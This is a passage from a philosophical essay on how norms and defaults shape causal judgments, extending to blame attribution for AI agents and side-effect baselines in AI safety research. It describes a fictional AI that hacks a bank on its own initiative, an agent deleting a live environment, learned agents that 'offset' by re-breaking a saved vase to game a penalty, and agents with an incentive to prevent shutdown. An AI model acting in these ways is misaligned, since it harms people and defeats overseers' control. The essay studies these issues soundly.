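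Güver and Kneer also object that most participants who compared the festival with and without the smoking ban gave different causal ratings. On this account, they argue, those participants must have understood the same question in two ways on the same page. That doesn't seem to follow, because participants may have understood it as a question about accountability both times, and thought that ignoring a smoking ban, unlike ignoring a dress code, makes a man more accountable for a fire.

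### When there is nobody to blame

Malfunctioning objects are a problem for all three accounts. Nobody blames a wire, but participants rated a wire as more of a cause when it was touching a battery it was not supposed to touch. Sytsma and Livengood could point out that people do say a faulty wire "was responsible" for a fire, but "responsible" there seems to mean little more than "the cause".

A second problem for the view that disapproval generally raises causal ratings comes from a study with a harmless outcome, a motion detector going off. When either person in the room was enough to set it off, participants rated Billy, one of the two, as *less* of a cause if he was breaking a rule by being there. On that view, his rating should have gone up.

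The table shows how we would expect a violation to affect a causal rating under the simplest version of each account. It includes Icard and colleagues' necessity-sufficiency model, in which norms affect which possibilities people imagine.

| Account | Pointless rule, one version read | Misplaced wire, both wires needed | Billy breaks a rule, either person enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame distorts judgment (Alicke) | Raises it | No effect | Raises it |
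| People answer a question about accountability (Samland and Waldmann) | Can raise it | No effect | Raises it |
| The concept includes responsibility (Sytsma and Livengood) | No effect | No effect | Raises it |
| People imagine alternatives to abnormal events (Icard and colleagues) | No effect | Raises it | Lowers it |
| What participants did | Raised it | Raised it | Lowered it |

No account fits all three results. The simplest explanation is probably that at least two processes are involved. People find it easier to imagine alternatives to something abnormal, whether a person or a wire, and disapproval has a further effect when a person is at fault. Gill and colleagues' results also suggest this, since ratings rose when two people both did wrong but not when two parts were both faulty. If so, the influence of norms could be only partly an error.

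### What selecting a cause is good for

Explaining the psychology of causal selection leaves open whether people would be better off without it. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe ask why we have a concept of actual causation when the equations already let us predict outcomes, plan interventions and answer questions about what would have happened.

Their example is a student who fails a test. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if the Earth's gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. All three statements may be true, but only the last is worth her attention. The equations identify everything that someone *could* change to get a different outcome, and a judgment of actual causation picks out what someone *should* change. In the story about the pens, stopping either person would have left a pen on the desk, but it would be odd to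 solve the problem by stopping the one who had permission.

Hitchcock and Knobe claim that the ordinary criteria for calling something a cause are worth having because they tend to pick out things suitable to change. They do not claim that "cause" means "suitable thing to change", or that people have this purpose in mind. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly proposed that, in accidents, whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost should be treated as the cause, though Hitchcock and Knobe's standard is not economic.

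The psychologist Tania Lombrozo makes a related argument, summarised by Halpern and Hitchcock. She thinks causal judgments pick out "portable" relations, meaning ones that also hold in other settings. A relation that depends on a coincidence is a poor guide to other cases. If she is right, a factor should seem less of a cause when it mattered only because of a fluke, even if nobody did anything wrong. In the board game, participants gave the coin less credit for Alex's win when he had also needed a double six, as her account predicts. But the necessity-sufficiency model predicts the same result, so the result doesn't favour her account over that model.

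These arguments justify some influence of norms but not all of it. Making everyone wear a green cap would not prevent a fire, so by Hitchcock and Knobe's own standard, people who count the missing cap against Mark are making a mistake. One such mistake doesn't refute a claim about what the criteria *tend* to do. A more serious difficulty is that the best thing to change depends on who will change it. The receptionist might do best to keep her pens in a drawer, even though leaving them on the desk broke no rule. And if a rule is bad, causal judgments that follow it will direct attention to the people who break it and away from the rule itself.

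### Blanchard and Schaffer's case against defaults

Even if norms usefully guide the choice of a cause, a theory of causation may not need to include them. Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer argue against including them in *Cause without Default* (2017). Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, identifies three objections in their chapter:

- Defaults are unnecessary. A better choice of variables handles the cases that seemed to need them, as an added variable does for bogus prevention.
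- Defaults are unclear. "Normal" covers several standards that can conflict, which gives a theorist "leeway to hand-write the result she wants". The four verdicts on the Amazon outage suggest that this is a fair worry.
- Defaults are psychologically implausible. People have a concept of causation that contains no norms, and general biases interfere with how they apply it. A theory of causation should no more include these biases than a theory of probability should include the gambler's fallacy.

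The philosopher David Rose goes further and concludes that philosophers should reject ordinary intuitions about actual causation.

Blanchard and Schaffer illustrate their alternative with flowers that die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people name only the gardener as a cause. Blanchard and Schaffer explain this with a general rule that a model should include only possibilities we take seriously. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that the Queen would water the flowers, so a suitable model has no variable for her.

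If they are right, people who disagree about a cause should also disagree about the model, and careful thought should remove the influence of norms. The persistent effect of the smoking ban counts against the second prediction. Researchers could test the first by asking participants what would have happened otherwise. For pointless rules, Güver and Kneer propose asking whether the outcome would have been less likely if Mark had followed the rule. If participants said yes, the effect of these rules would come partly from a mistaken view of the facts.

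Fischer accepts that adjusting the model can solve the cases with matching equations, but he objects that deciding what to take seriously reintroduces norms. Someone who believes that watering the flowers is the Queen's job and not the gardener's would leave the gardener out of the model, and her odd belief would then distort the model as well as the verdict. If judgments about what is normal must enter somewhere, it seems better to record them as defaults, where other people can see and dispute them.

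Fischer also defends defaults because they help people find out what they disagree about. One of his examples is a claim by Frontex, the EU's border agency, that rescue missions near Libya contributed to a rise in migrant deaths between 2015 and 2016 by encouraging more and riskier crossings. The research group Forensic Oceanography disputed this, and Fischer interprets its criticism as an attack on Frontex's causal model, and so as a disagreement about what depends on what. When people accept the same model, a separate record of defaults shows that their disagreement is about norms.

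People's reasons do not always fit this division, as Fischer points out in the case of omissions. Halpern and Hitchcock represent Michael Moore's view that omissions are never causes as a ranking on which not acting is always more normal. But acting is sometimes more normal, since people usually breathe and the law sometimes requires them to help others. Moore's claim is about the metaphysics of causation and does not depend on what is normal.

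### Does objective dependence answer the worry?

Halpern and Hitchcock expect readers to object that norms would make causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. They reply that this is true of actual causation but not of causal structure, the pattern of dependence that the equations describe. They describe actual causation as a specialised notion that we use after the event, largely to decide who was responsible. They think philosophers tend to mistake it for causation in general, partly because English expresses it with the simple verb "cause".

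This reply answers the worry that nothing about causation would be objective, since whether the outage would have happened with narrower permissions does not depend on anyone's values. But it still allows two people to accept the same equations and disagree about whether someone accused of causing harm did cause it, and the facts about dependence will not settle their disagreement. The objective part is also smaller than it first appears, because it depends on a choice of variables that Halpern and Hitchcock themselves consider partly subjective.

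Their reply also creates a risk of counting the same fault twice. Suppose that, to decide how much to blame an engineer for an outage, a tribunal first asks whether she caused it. If it calls her a cause partly because she broke a rule, and then blames her both for causing the outage and for breaking the rule, it has counted the violation against her twice. The tribunal can avoid this by first asking only whether the outage depended on what she did, and considering the rule when it assigns blame.

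### Stating the cause of a harm impartially

Suppose an investigator has to write a short statement of what caused the Amazon outage. Mill, Lewis and Hall's view implies that she should report the permissions, the agent's act and the missing approval all as causes. She can't list everything, since the full list goes back to the invention of computers, but she can say why she stopped where she did.

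If Alicke is right, she should work out what the outage depended on before she learns who broke which rule. For each violation, she could ask whether she would assign the same causal role to an identical act that broke no rule. Courts have a similar problem when they rely on ordinary judgment. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court appealed to "the common understanding of causation". Güver and Kneer warn that jurors may exaggerate the causal role of defendants whose conduct was objectionable in some irrelevant way. They tested only American participants, on three stories, so they also call for tests in other countries and on professional judges.

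Samland and Waldmann's account suggests splitting the statement into two parts, one on what produced the outage and one on who should answer for it. On Hitchcock and Knobe's account, she would need to know who will use the statement, because Amazon can change both Kiro's design and the permissions it gives Kiro, while a customer may be able to change only the permissions it gives. Blanchard and Schaffer would have her defend her choice of variables without appealing to defaults.

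Sytsma and Livengood's account leaves her the least room for neutrality. If the ordinary word "cause" includes responsibility, she can't use it without taking a position on who was responsible. At most, she can judge everyone by the same kind of norm. Oddly, their account also implies that a reader who thinks software cannot be responsible for anything might find the phrase "user error, not AI" correct even if the agent deleted the environment without asking. But the ratings for misplaced wires suggest that most people would still be willing to call the agent a cause.

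## Do people apply the same defaults to AI systems as to humans?

People could judge an AI agent by the rules it is supposed to follow, as they judge a colleague, or by how it is meant to work, as they judge a wire. They might also expect more or less of it than of a person. An act that seems normal for a human could then seem abnormal for an AI, and people would see one as more of a cause than the other even if both did the same thing. But people who use the same default for both may still rate them differently if they think that an AI intends less harm, foresees less or has less control over what it does.

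### An AI that hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments about a fictional crime. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself that the best way is to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far Henry and the AI each caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could foresee it. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without Henry and without the AI.

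The 50 people in the first experiment rated the AI as more of a cause than Henry (an average of 80.4 against 42.2). They also blamed the AI more (78.4 against 45) and thought it better able to foresee the loss (67.9 against 38.1). Of the explanations they gave for their answers, 26 percent mentioned intent or foresight, 20 percent autonomy and 18 percent a broken norm.

The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Henry orders the AI to get the money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In another, he asks only for money, as before. In the third, he tells the AI that he hopes to fund a political campaign, and it decides to seek power and hack the bank for money.

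| | AI as cause | Henry as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Henry asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Carro and Lagnado attribute the reversal between the first two rows to autonomy. An AI that follows orders looks like a tool under Henry's control, so people trace the loss back to him. In an earlier study by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, where one person instigated an act and another carried it out, participants generally saw the person who carried it out as the cause.

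However, whether Henry violates a norm changes along with the AI's autonomy. When Henry orders the hacking, he and the AI both do something illegal, but when he asks only for money, he does nothing wrong. His rating might have fallen because he was innocent rather than because the AI was independent. The necessity-sufficiency model predicts the direction of both changes from norms alone. The loss required both the request and the hacking, so making the request illegal should raise Henry's rating and lower the AI's.

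Without a further assumption, the model doesn't explain the gap in the first row. If the order and the hacking are equally abnormal, Henry and the AI should get the same rating, but Henry's was 20 points higher. Either people see an AI that hacks on command as less abnormal, or something other than norms affects the ratings.

The last row changes the AI's autonomy without making Henry do anything wrong, and the ratings hardly changed. Perhaps the only autonomy that matters to people is choosing the means. Oddly, Henry was still rated 48 out of 100 for telling a computer about his political ambitions. Carro and Lagnado think people attribute a lot of causation to any human who seems to have even slight control over an AI.

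### When the AI gives the orders

A third experiment, with 160 people, swapped the roles. Henry does the hacking, and the AI tells him either to infiltrate the bank's accounts or only to generate money quickly. The table compares the causal ratings with those from the second experiment.

| Instruction | Role | Rating if human | Rating if AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Gives the instruction | 82.0 | 56.3 |
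| Hack the bank | Does the hacking | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Make money | Gives the instruction | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Make money | Does the hacking | 92.7 | 79.5 |

In every row, the human got a rating 13 to 26 points higher than an AI in the same role. The ratings come from separate experiments, and the stories differ slightly. For example, Henry is "malicious" in one and the AI is "rogue" in another. But the gaps in ratings are large and all in the same direction.

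Participants saw the human as more of a cause, but this doesn't seem to come from different views about what the loss depended on. Their estimates of how likely the loss would have been without the human or the AI did not differ significantly in any row.

Defaults could explain this for the rows about hacking, if people think a crime departs further from the norm when a human commits it. They explain the innocent instruction to make money less well. An AI telling a man to make money for its political campaign is at least as strange as a man telling an AI to make money for his. If people were responding to abnormality, the AI should have got the higher rating, but it got 27.4 and Henry got 50.9. Intention or control is a better explanation. A person can ignore an AI's suggestion and doesn't need one to start robbing banks, whereas an AI may seem to do little until someone gives it a task.

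### Would the loss have happened without the user?

Participants in the first experiment thought the loss would have been more likely without Henry than without the AI, even though Henry's request started the sequence of events. On average, they rated its likelihood at 38.3 out of 100 without Henry and 16.1 without the AI. Their answers about Henry varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.7, probably because some people thought the loss almost impossible without him and others thought it likely.

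The question doesn't specify what happens instead. If we remove Henry's request and change nothing else, nobody hacks the bank. But in the story, millions of people use this AI, and it is easy to imagine one of them asking it for quick money. Participants who gave high answers may have imagined another way for the hacking to begin. If so, they used a different default world from those who gave low answers, and both groups could be right about the world they imagined. Carro and Lagnado's question could not distinguish the two groups, but asking participants to describe what they imagined would do so.

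The fourth experiment, which added a careless developer to the story, supports this interpretation. When Henry had ordered the hacking, participants rated the likelihood that the loss would have occurred without him at 58.8, up from 24.0 in the second experiment. When he had asked only for money, they rated it at 57.4. If a company has released an AI that is prone to hacking banks, the loss depends less on which user prompts it.

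Participants still rated Henry 85.7 as a cause when he ordered the hacking, although on average they thought the loss was more likely than not to happen without him. The but-for test can't easily explain this, but the backup assassin case suggests an explanation. Another user might have made the request, but nobody else did, and if we hold that fact fixed, the loss depended on Henry.

### Developers and components

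In one version of the fourth experiment, the developer learns in testing that the AI can suggest attacks on banks but releases it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Henry then orders the hacking. In the other version, the developer doesn't test security adequately, and Henry asks for money and leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes shopping.

| | Henry as cause | AI as cause | Developer as cause |
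|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hacking | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Henry asks for money | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

The developer was the furthest from the hacking, but its rating did not differ significantly from the higher of the other two ratings in either version. Carro and Lagnado contrast this result with the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody will be responsible for what autonomous systems do. The result shows at least that ordinary people readily hold someone responsible, but it does not show that they are right to do so.

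Carro and Lagnado also report that adding the developer lowered Henry's rating from 50.9 to 38.1 when he had asked only for money, while the AI's rating did not change significantly. They conclude that a new human in the chain affects only how people judge other humans. If so, one human's wrongdoing supersedes another human's contribution but not an AI's. But the drop in Henry's rating is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the 50.9 comes from a story in which he wanted the money for a political campaign, and the story with the developer leaves that out. The first experiment's story also left out the campaign, and Henry's rating there was 42.2, only about 4 points higher than with the developer.

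The fifth experiment divided the AI into a language model, which interprets the request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. When Henry had asked only for money, participants gave the tool 78.4, the language model 68.7 and Henry 25.0. When he had ordered the hacking, they gave him 88.7, the tool 56.7 and the language model 51.8. The difference between the two components in that case was not significant. When the AI chose the means, participants gave a higher rating to the component that acted last, which resembles what Cheung and colleagues found with two humans.

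Henry's rating of 25.0 is well below his rating in either earlier experiment with the same request. The story now described the AI as two things instead of one, but it told participants nothing new about what Henry had done, and their ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. As Halpern and Hitchcock argued, the choice of variables in a causal model can affect a causal judgment before anyone considers what is normal. A company might therefore shift attention away from users, or towards them, by choosing how finely to divide its product when describing it.

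### When the human and the machine act independently

In all these stories, either Henry or the AI prompts the other, which makes it hard to separate autonomy from wrongdoing. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) instead used stories in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm. Its three studies had 628 participants in total and covered automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed an agent more when it had violated a norm, and the size of this effect did not differ between humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, again regardless of which was the machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that when people see machines as autonomous, they hold them to the same moral standards as humans.

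If that is right, much of the difference in the hacking experiments may be due to the AI's apparent lack of independence. That can't explain the whole difference, because participants blamed a human who chose to hack the bank more than an AI that chose to do so (93.9 against 73.8). One possible reason is that hacking a bank is a deliberate crime. A doctor or driver can break a norm through carelessness, so doubts about whether a machine has intentions may matter less in those settings.

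Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, also found little difference in how people judge a human and an AI in the same job. In their story, a clinician refers a patient to a mental health service, where she talks to either Ben, a human helpline worker, or BeBetter, an AI assistant. The therapist is warm, follows a script or is uncaring, and the patient harms herself a few hours later. The 298 participants gave Ben and BeBetter similar ratings for causation and blame at each level of empathy. They apparently expected some care from both.

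When the therapist was scripted or uncaring, participants thought Ben was better able than BeBetter to foresee the harm, but they did not rate him as more of a cause. This counts against foresight as a general explanation for why people rate humans higher.

When Ben was scripted or uncaring, participants saw him as more of a cause than the founder who ran the training. They did not make this distinction between BeBetter and the founder whose company developed it. One participant wrote that the founder should have trained the software better before "playing with people's lives". So people can apply the same default to a human therapist and an AI therapist but different defaults to the person in charge of each. A trainer can reasonably expect an employee to use some judgment, but people may expect a developer to have settled in advance how a program behaves.

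### What the agent could have done instead

A default has to include some alternative to what happened, and people may find more alternatives for something that seems to act on its own. Gonzalez, Gerstenberg and Phillips tested this with animated balls in *Causal Reasoning Across Agents and Objects*. In their first experiment, 105 people watched one ball knock another into or away from a pocket on a billiard table. The first ball either rolled like an ordinary object or moved as though it had a goal. Participants rated the goal-directed balls at 87 out of 100 for seeming alive and the others at 34. But when the collision and its effects were the same, the way the ball moved made no difference to how much they thought it caused the result.

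In the second experiment, the ball could have changed the outcome. It hit another ball that was already rolling toward a tower of blocks, and the other ball then knocked the tower down, as it would have done anyway. All 210 participants saw the same collision, but some had first watched the ball chase and play with the other ball, which made the ball seem alive. These participants rated the ball as more of a cause. They also agreed more that the tower would have stood without it (51.0 against 30.4), perhaps because they imagined the ball deciding to save the tower. A statistical analysis suggested that the belief that the tower would have stood accounted for part of the difference in causal ratings.

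In the third experiment, the ball from behind either had the job of guarding the tower, had built the tower and wanted to protect it, or was an ordinary object. Participants rated the guard, but not the builder, as more of a cause than the ordinary ball. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because the builder did not seem to want the tower to fall. That is plausible, but if so, alternatives can't be the whole explanation. Participants who were asked about alternatives thought the tower would probably have stood if the guard or the builder had moved differently, and their ratings for the two were similar (70.5 and 63.1). An AI that could easily have acted otherwise may still seem like less of a cause if people think it did not mean to do harm.

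Research on self-driving cars suggests that people expect more of them than of human drivers. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied crashes in which a self-driving car was not at fault, and found that people imagined what the car might have done differently. People rarely do this for a human driver who did nothing wrong. If people assume that a self-driving car should avoid even the crashes that other drivers cause, any crash departs from its default. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, predicted that manufacturers might be held liable for such crashes.

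Other results fit the same explanation:

- Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, found that 2,647 people placed more blame on self-driving cars than on human drivers when the story left out the details of the accident. With no details to go on, participants had to rely on what they assumed about each kind of driver.
- Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that the difficulty of a situation affected how much people blamed both kinds of driver, but that they blamed the automated vehicle more regardless.
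- Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, connect blame to what people believe these cars can do. A default based on such beliefs may change as people gain experience of the cars.

People can reasonably imagine that a blameless car could have acted differently. Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* describes a robotaxi that brakes harder than human drivers expect, so other cars keep running into it. None of these crashes would be its fault, but its braking might double the number of people injured.

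This doesn't seem to describe Waymo's driverless taxis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that other vehicles hit them from behind 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven cars in the same areas. That is a general tendency, however, and a particular crash may still have depended on how the taxi braked.

People can also hold machines to different rules. Carro and Lagnado note that in a 2015 study of moral dilemmas by Bertram Malle and colleagues, participants blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. This is a difference in prescriptive defaults because it concerns what a robot should do, not what it intended or could control.

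### Misconduct or malfunction?

When an AI agent deletes a live system, we could say that it broke a rule or that it malfunctioned. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jonathan Kominsky and Jonathan Phillips, *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*, as evidence that people use the same kind of counterfactual reasoning about rule-breaking and malfunctions. If so, either description could make the AI seem more of a cause, because either brings to mind a world in which it behaved as it should.

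The choice of description may still matter when several things go wrong, because Gill and colleagues found different patterns for pairs of wrongdoers and pairs of faulty parts. Researchers could test how people think of AI by comparing the ratings of two AI agents when both do something they were not supposed to do and when neither does. If each agent's rating is much higher when both do, participants are probably treating the fault as misconduct. If the ratings are about the same, participants seem to be treating it more like a malfunction.

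The same distinction could explain why participants gave the AI a lower rating than Henry when he ordered the hacking. Breaking into accounts is illegal, so by a prescriptive norm both did wrong. But people usually expect software to do what its user tells it, so by a functional norm the AI was behaving normally. Someone who thinks a well-made AI refuses criminal orders would see a malfunction, and might rate both the AI and its developer higher. That person would be applying a different default to the AI, without necessarily disagreeing about what it intended.

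What a machine is called also has some effect on how much people blame it. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, gave people descriptions of accidents, such as a factory worker whose shoulder is pierced by a metal rod on a production line. The descriptions differed only in whether they called the equipment an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In the first study, 145 participants blamed the robot 0.29 points more than the machine on a seven-point scale and attributed 0.27 points more agency to it, meaning abilities such as self-control. A second study, with 143 people, found differences of 0.35 and 0.30. In the first study, the label did not significantly affect how much participants blamed the manager responsible for safety.

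The label therefore has a small effect, at least when the accident suggests no decision by the machine. The press reports about Kiro did describe a decision, whereas Amazon compared Kiro with any other developer tool. Readers of the press reports may have been more inclined to see misconduct.

### When the human is supposed to be in control

Self-driving cars do not always get more of the blame. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes research with almost 5,000 people on cars that share the driving with a person. When the car and the person both made mistakes that led to an accident, participants blamed the person more. The researchers suggest that people don't see the car as a free agent. This explanation is about control and resembles Carro and Lagnado's explanation of why Henry got the higher rating when he ordered the hacking.

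But people can also overestimate a human's control. Avery (2022) studied systems in which a machine hands a task to a person, sometimes so late or so badly that the person probably can't do it adequately. Jury-eligible participants still placed most of the fault on the person, whether they were asked about factual cause, blame or legal liability. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports a similar pattern for crashes that drivers could not reasonably avoid.

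Part of the problem may be the default that people choose for the driver. She is supposed to take over in time, so her failure stands out when people apply a prescriptive norm. Under a statistical norm her failure is expected, because almost nobody could have taken over in time. Participants who use the prescriptive norm may be comparing what she did with something that was never possible. If so, asking how quickly people can react would be more useful than arguing further about who was responsible.

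The occupants of fully driverless cars have no such task, and the evidence about them is mixed. A study of 396 people, *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, found that participants gave users little blame and placed much more on manufacturers and the government. Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that people still hold occupants responsible to some extent. Participants expected occupants to foresee what might happen if they used a driverless car, although they did not think occupants had more control over the driving. The relevant alternative for an occupant is then taking a different car, and for someone who deploys an AI agent it may be giving the task to a person.

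## With what should an AI agent's conduct be compared?

We can compare an AI agent's conduct with that of a person who might have done the job, with the world as it was before the agent started, with a world in which it did nothing, or with a world in which someone else gave the same help. These comparisons can lead to opposite verdicts on the same conduct, often because they suit different questions, such as whether the agent damaged something, whether it did its job well, and whether stopping it would have prevented the damage.

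Anyone programming a measure of an agent's effects has to choose the comparison beforehand. A baseline is a default world that a rule fixes in advance for this purpose. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of research on AI systems that change as little as possible, uses "default world" in nearly the same sense.

### Three baselines for side effects

Much of the early work was about side effects, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal. A robot that has to carry a box across a room might break a vase in its path because its instructions don't mention vases. Nobody can list everything it should leave alone, so researchers tried penalising change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent receives

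task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the two states differ and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the time saved by walking into a vase isn't worth the penalty, but the reward for making an omelette is worth breaking some eggs.

One of their measures, relative reachability, is

d = the average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0),

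where R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s. A broken vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, and a hundred broken vases put more states out of reach than one does.

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
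- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

In one of their tests, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The table shows the difference attributed to the agent under each baseline.

| What happens | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
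|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores the vase, which breaks | A broken vase | Nothing | Nothing |
| The agent takes the vase off the belt | A moved vase | A saved vase, at every later step | A saved vase, once |
| The agent takes the vase off, then puts it back, and it breaks | A broken vase | Nothing, in the end | A saved vase, then a broken one |

In the first row, an agent that did nothing gets the blame under the starting-state baseline. An agent trained with this baseline has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and they tested for it with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish is on its way to a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Without any penalty, the agent usually left the dish on the belt. With the relative reachability penalty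 and the starting-state baseline, it took the dish off.

The inaction baseline avoids interference, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. But the vase breaks in the baseline world, so an agent that saves it is penalized at every later step for the difference. The agent does best by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward and putting the vase back so that it breaks. This is called offsetting, and the agents learned to do it under every penalty that covered gains as well as losses. When the penalty covered only irreversible losses, they left the vase safe, since moving a vase can be undone.

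Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized once for each change, at the step when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline worked well in the vase test. However, the baseline alone misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt, nothing breaks at that step, and by the time the vase falls, the baseline already includes the fall. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts, one in which the agent does nothing after placing the vase and one in which it does nothing instead of placing it. The vase breaks only in the first forecast, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it places the vase.

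The two inaction baselines are versions of the but-for test. One applies the test to everything the agent has done since it began, and the other to its latest act. The starting-state baseline instead treats every change as the agent's doing, so it is a poor guide to causation wherever other people or natural processes also cause changes.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

A but-for test that removes an agent's act must replace it with something, and doing nothing can cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing at any moment, the car would crash. The agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Compared with doing nothing, almost anything the agent does short of crashing looks like an improvement.

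Starting from the beginning of the journey doesn't necessarily help, because an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*). Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but acknowledge that it is hard to define one that works for every task. Engineers who debug agents face a similar choice and often replace a suspect action with a corrected one, as the next section explains.

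Stopping can also cause harm. In December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. If we compare a stationary taxi with one that does nothing, we find no difference to attribute to it. If we compare it with a world where Waymo never put the taxi on the road, the blocked street is an effect of the taxi. "The agent does nothing" and "nobody deployed the agent" are therefore different baselines, though they are easy to confuse.

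Later work also showed that offsetting is sometimes desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under stepwise inaction with forecasts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. They argue that offsetting is good when it reverses a means to the task, such as an open door, and bad when it reverses the goal of the task, such as a saved vase. The existing baselines allow both kinds of offsetting or neither.

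One proposal was to allow all offsetting and to keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays complete. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning rewards after it finishes has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise that compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had stopped acting a short time earlier. A robot would then close the door behind it but would not try to undo changes from long ago, which people may have come to rely on. The compromise seems sensible, but the length of that period is only a rough substitute for what the person who set the task wanted. A description of the agent's physical effects doesn't contain that information.

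The world without the agent is still used as a baseline, but for a different purpose. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses it to separate catastrophes from lesser failures. The paper's "baseline value" is how good the future would be, by the designer's own preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. Anything below that is detrimental. The "orthogonal value" is how good a future would be if it were unrelated to what people want, such as one in which the world is arranged at random. A failure is more severe the further the agent brings things down from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase brings them barely below the baseline, much less far than an agent that undoes most of what people have built.

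Under this definition, saving a vase counts as a gain, so an agent judged by it would have no reason to break the vase again. But the definition requires someone to specify what people value, and penalties on change in general were an attempt to avoid that.

### Two formal definitions of harm

Two papers from 2022 define what it means for a single act to harm a particular person. Both definitions require a default, but the default applies to a different part of each.

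Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the actual outcome with the outcome of a default action. Let U be the utility of an outcome, a number for how good it is for the person affected. When there is no uncertainty about what would have happened,

harm = max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action)),

benefit = max(0, U(actual action) − U(default action)).

When there is uncertainty, they average over what the default action might have led to, given what in fact happened.

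Richens and colleagues illustrate their definition of harm with a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom survive anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. The survival rate is the same, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer treatment 1. If the default action is not to treat, treatment 1 harms nobody and has an expected benefit of 0.3. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived without it. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, so an AI system that only maximises survival would rank them equally. Richens and colleagues propose giving extra weight to harm.

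Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead. This is a level of well-being, and no particular action has to lead to it. They combine it with contrastive causation, in which one act *rather than another* causes one outcome *rather than another*. An act harms someone if two conditions hold:

- H1: The actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
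- H2: There is an alternative act such that the actual act, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

It *strictly* harms the person if a third condition also holds:

- H3: The alternative act would not have led to something worse than the actual outcome.

H2 uses Halpern's modified definition of causation, so we may hold other variables at their actual values while we change the act. In H3 we change only the act and let the other variables take whatever values result.

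H1 separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. A waiter is always better off with a tip than without one. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default utility includes one, so a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the same customer does no harm, even though the equations and the utilities are the same.

#### One case under both definitions

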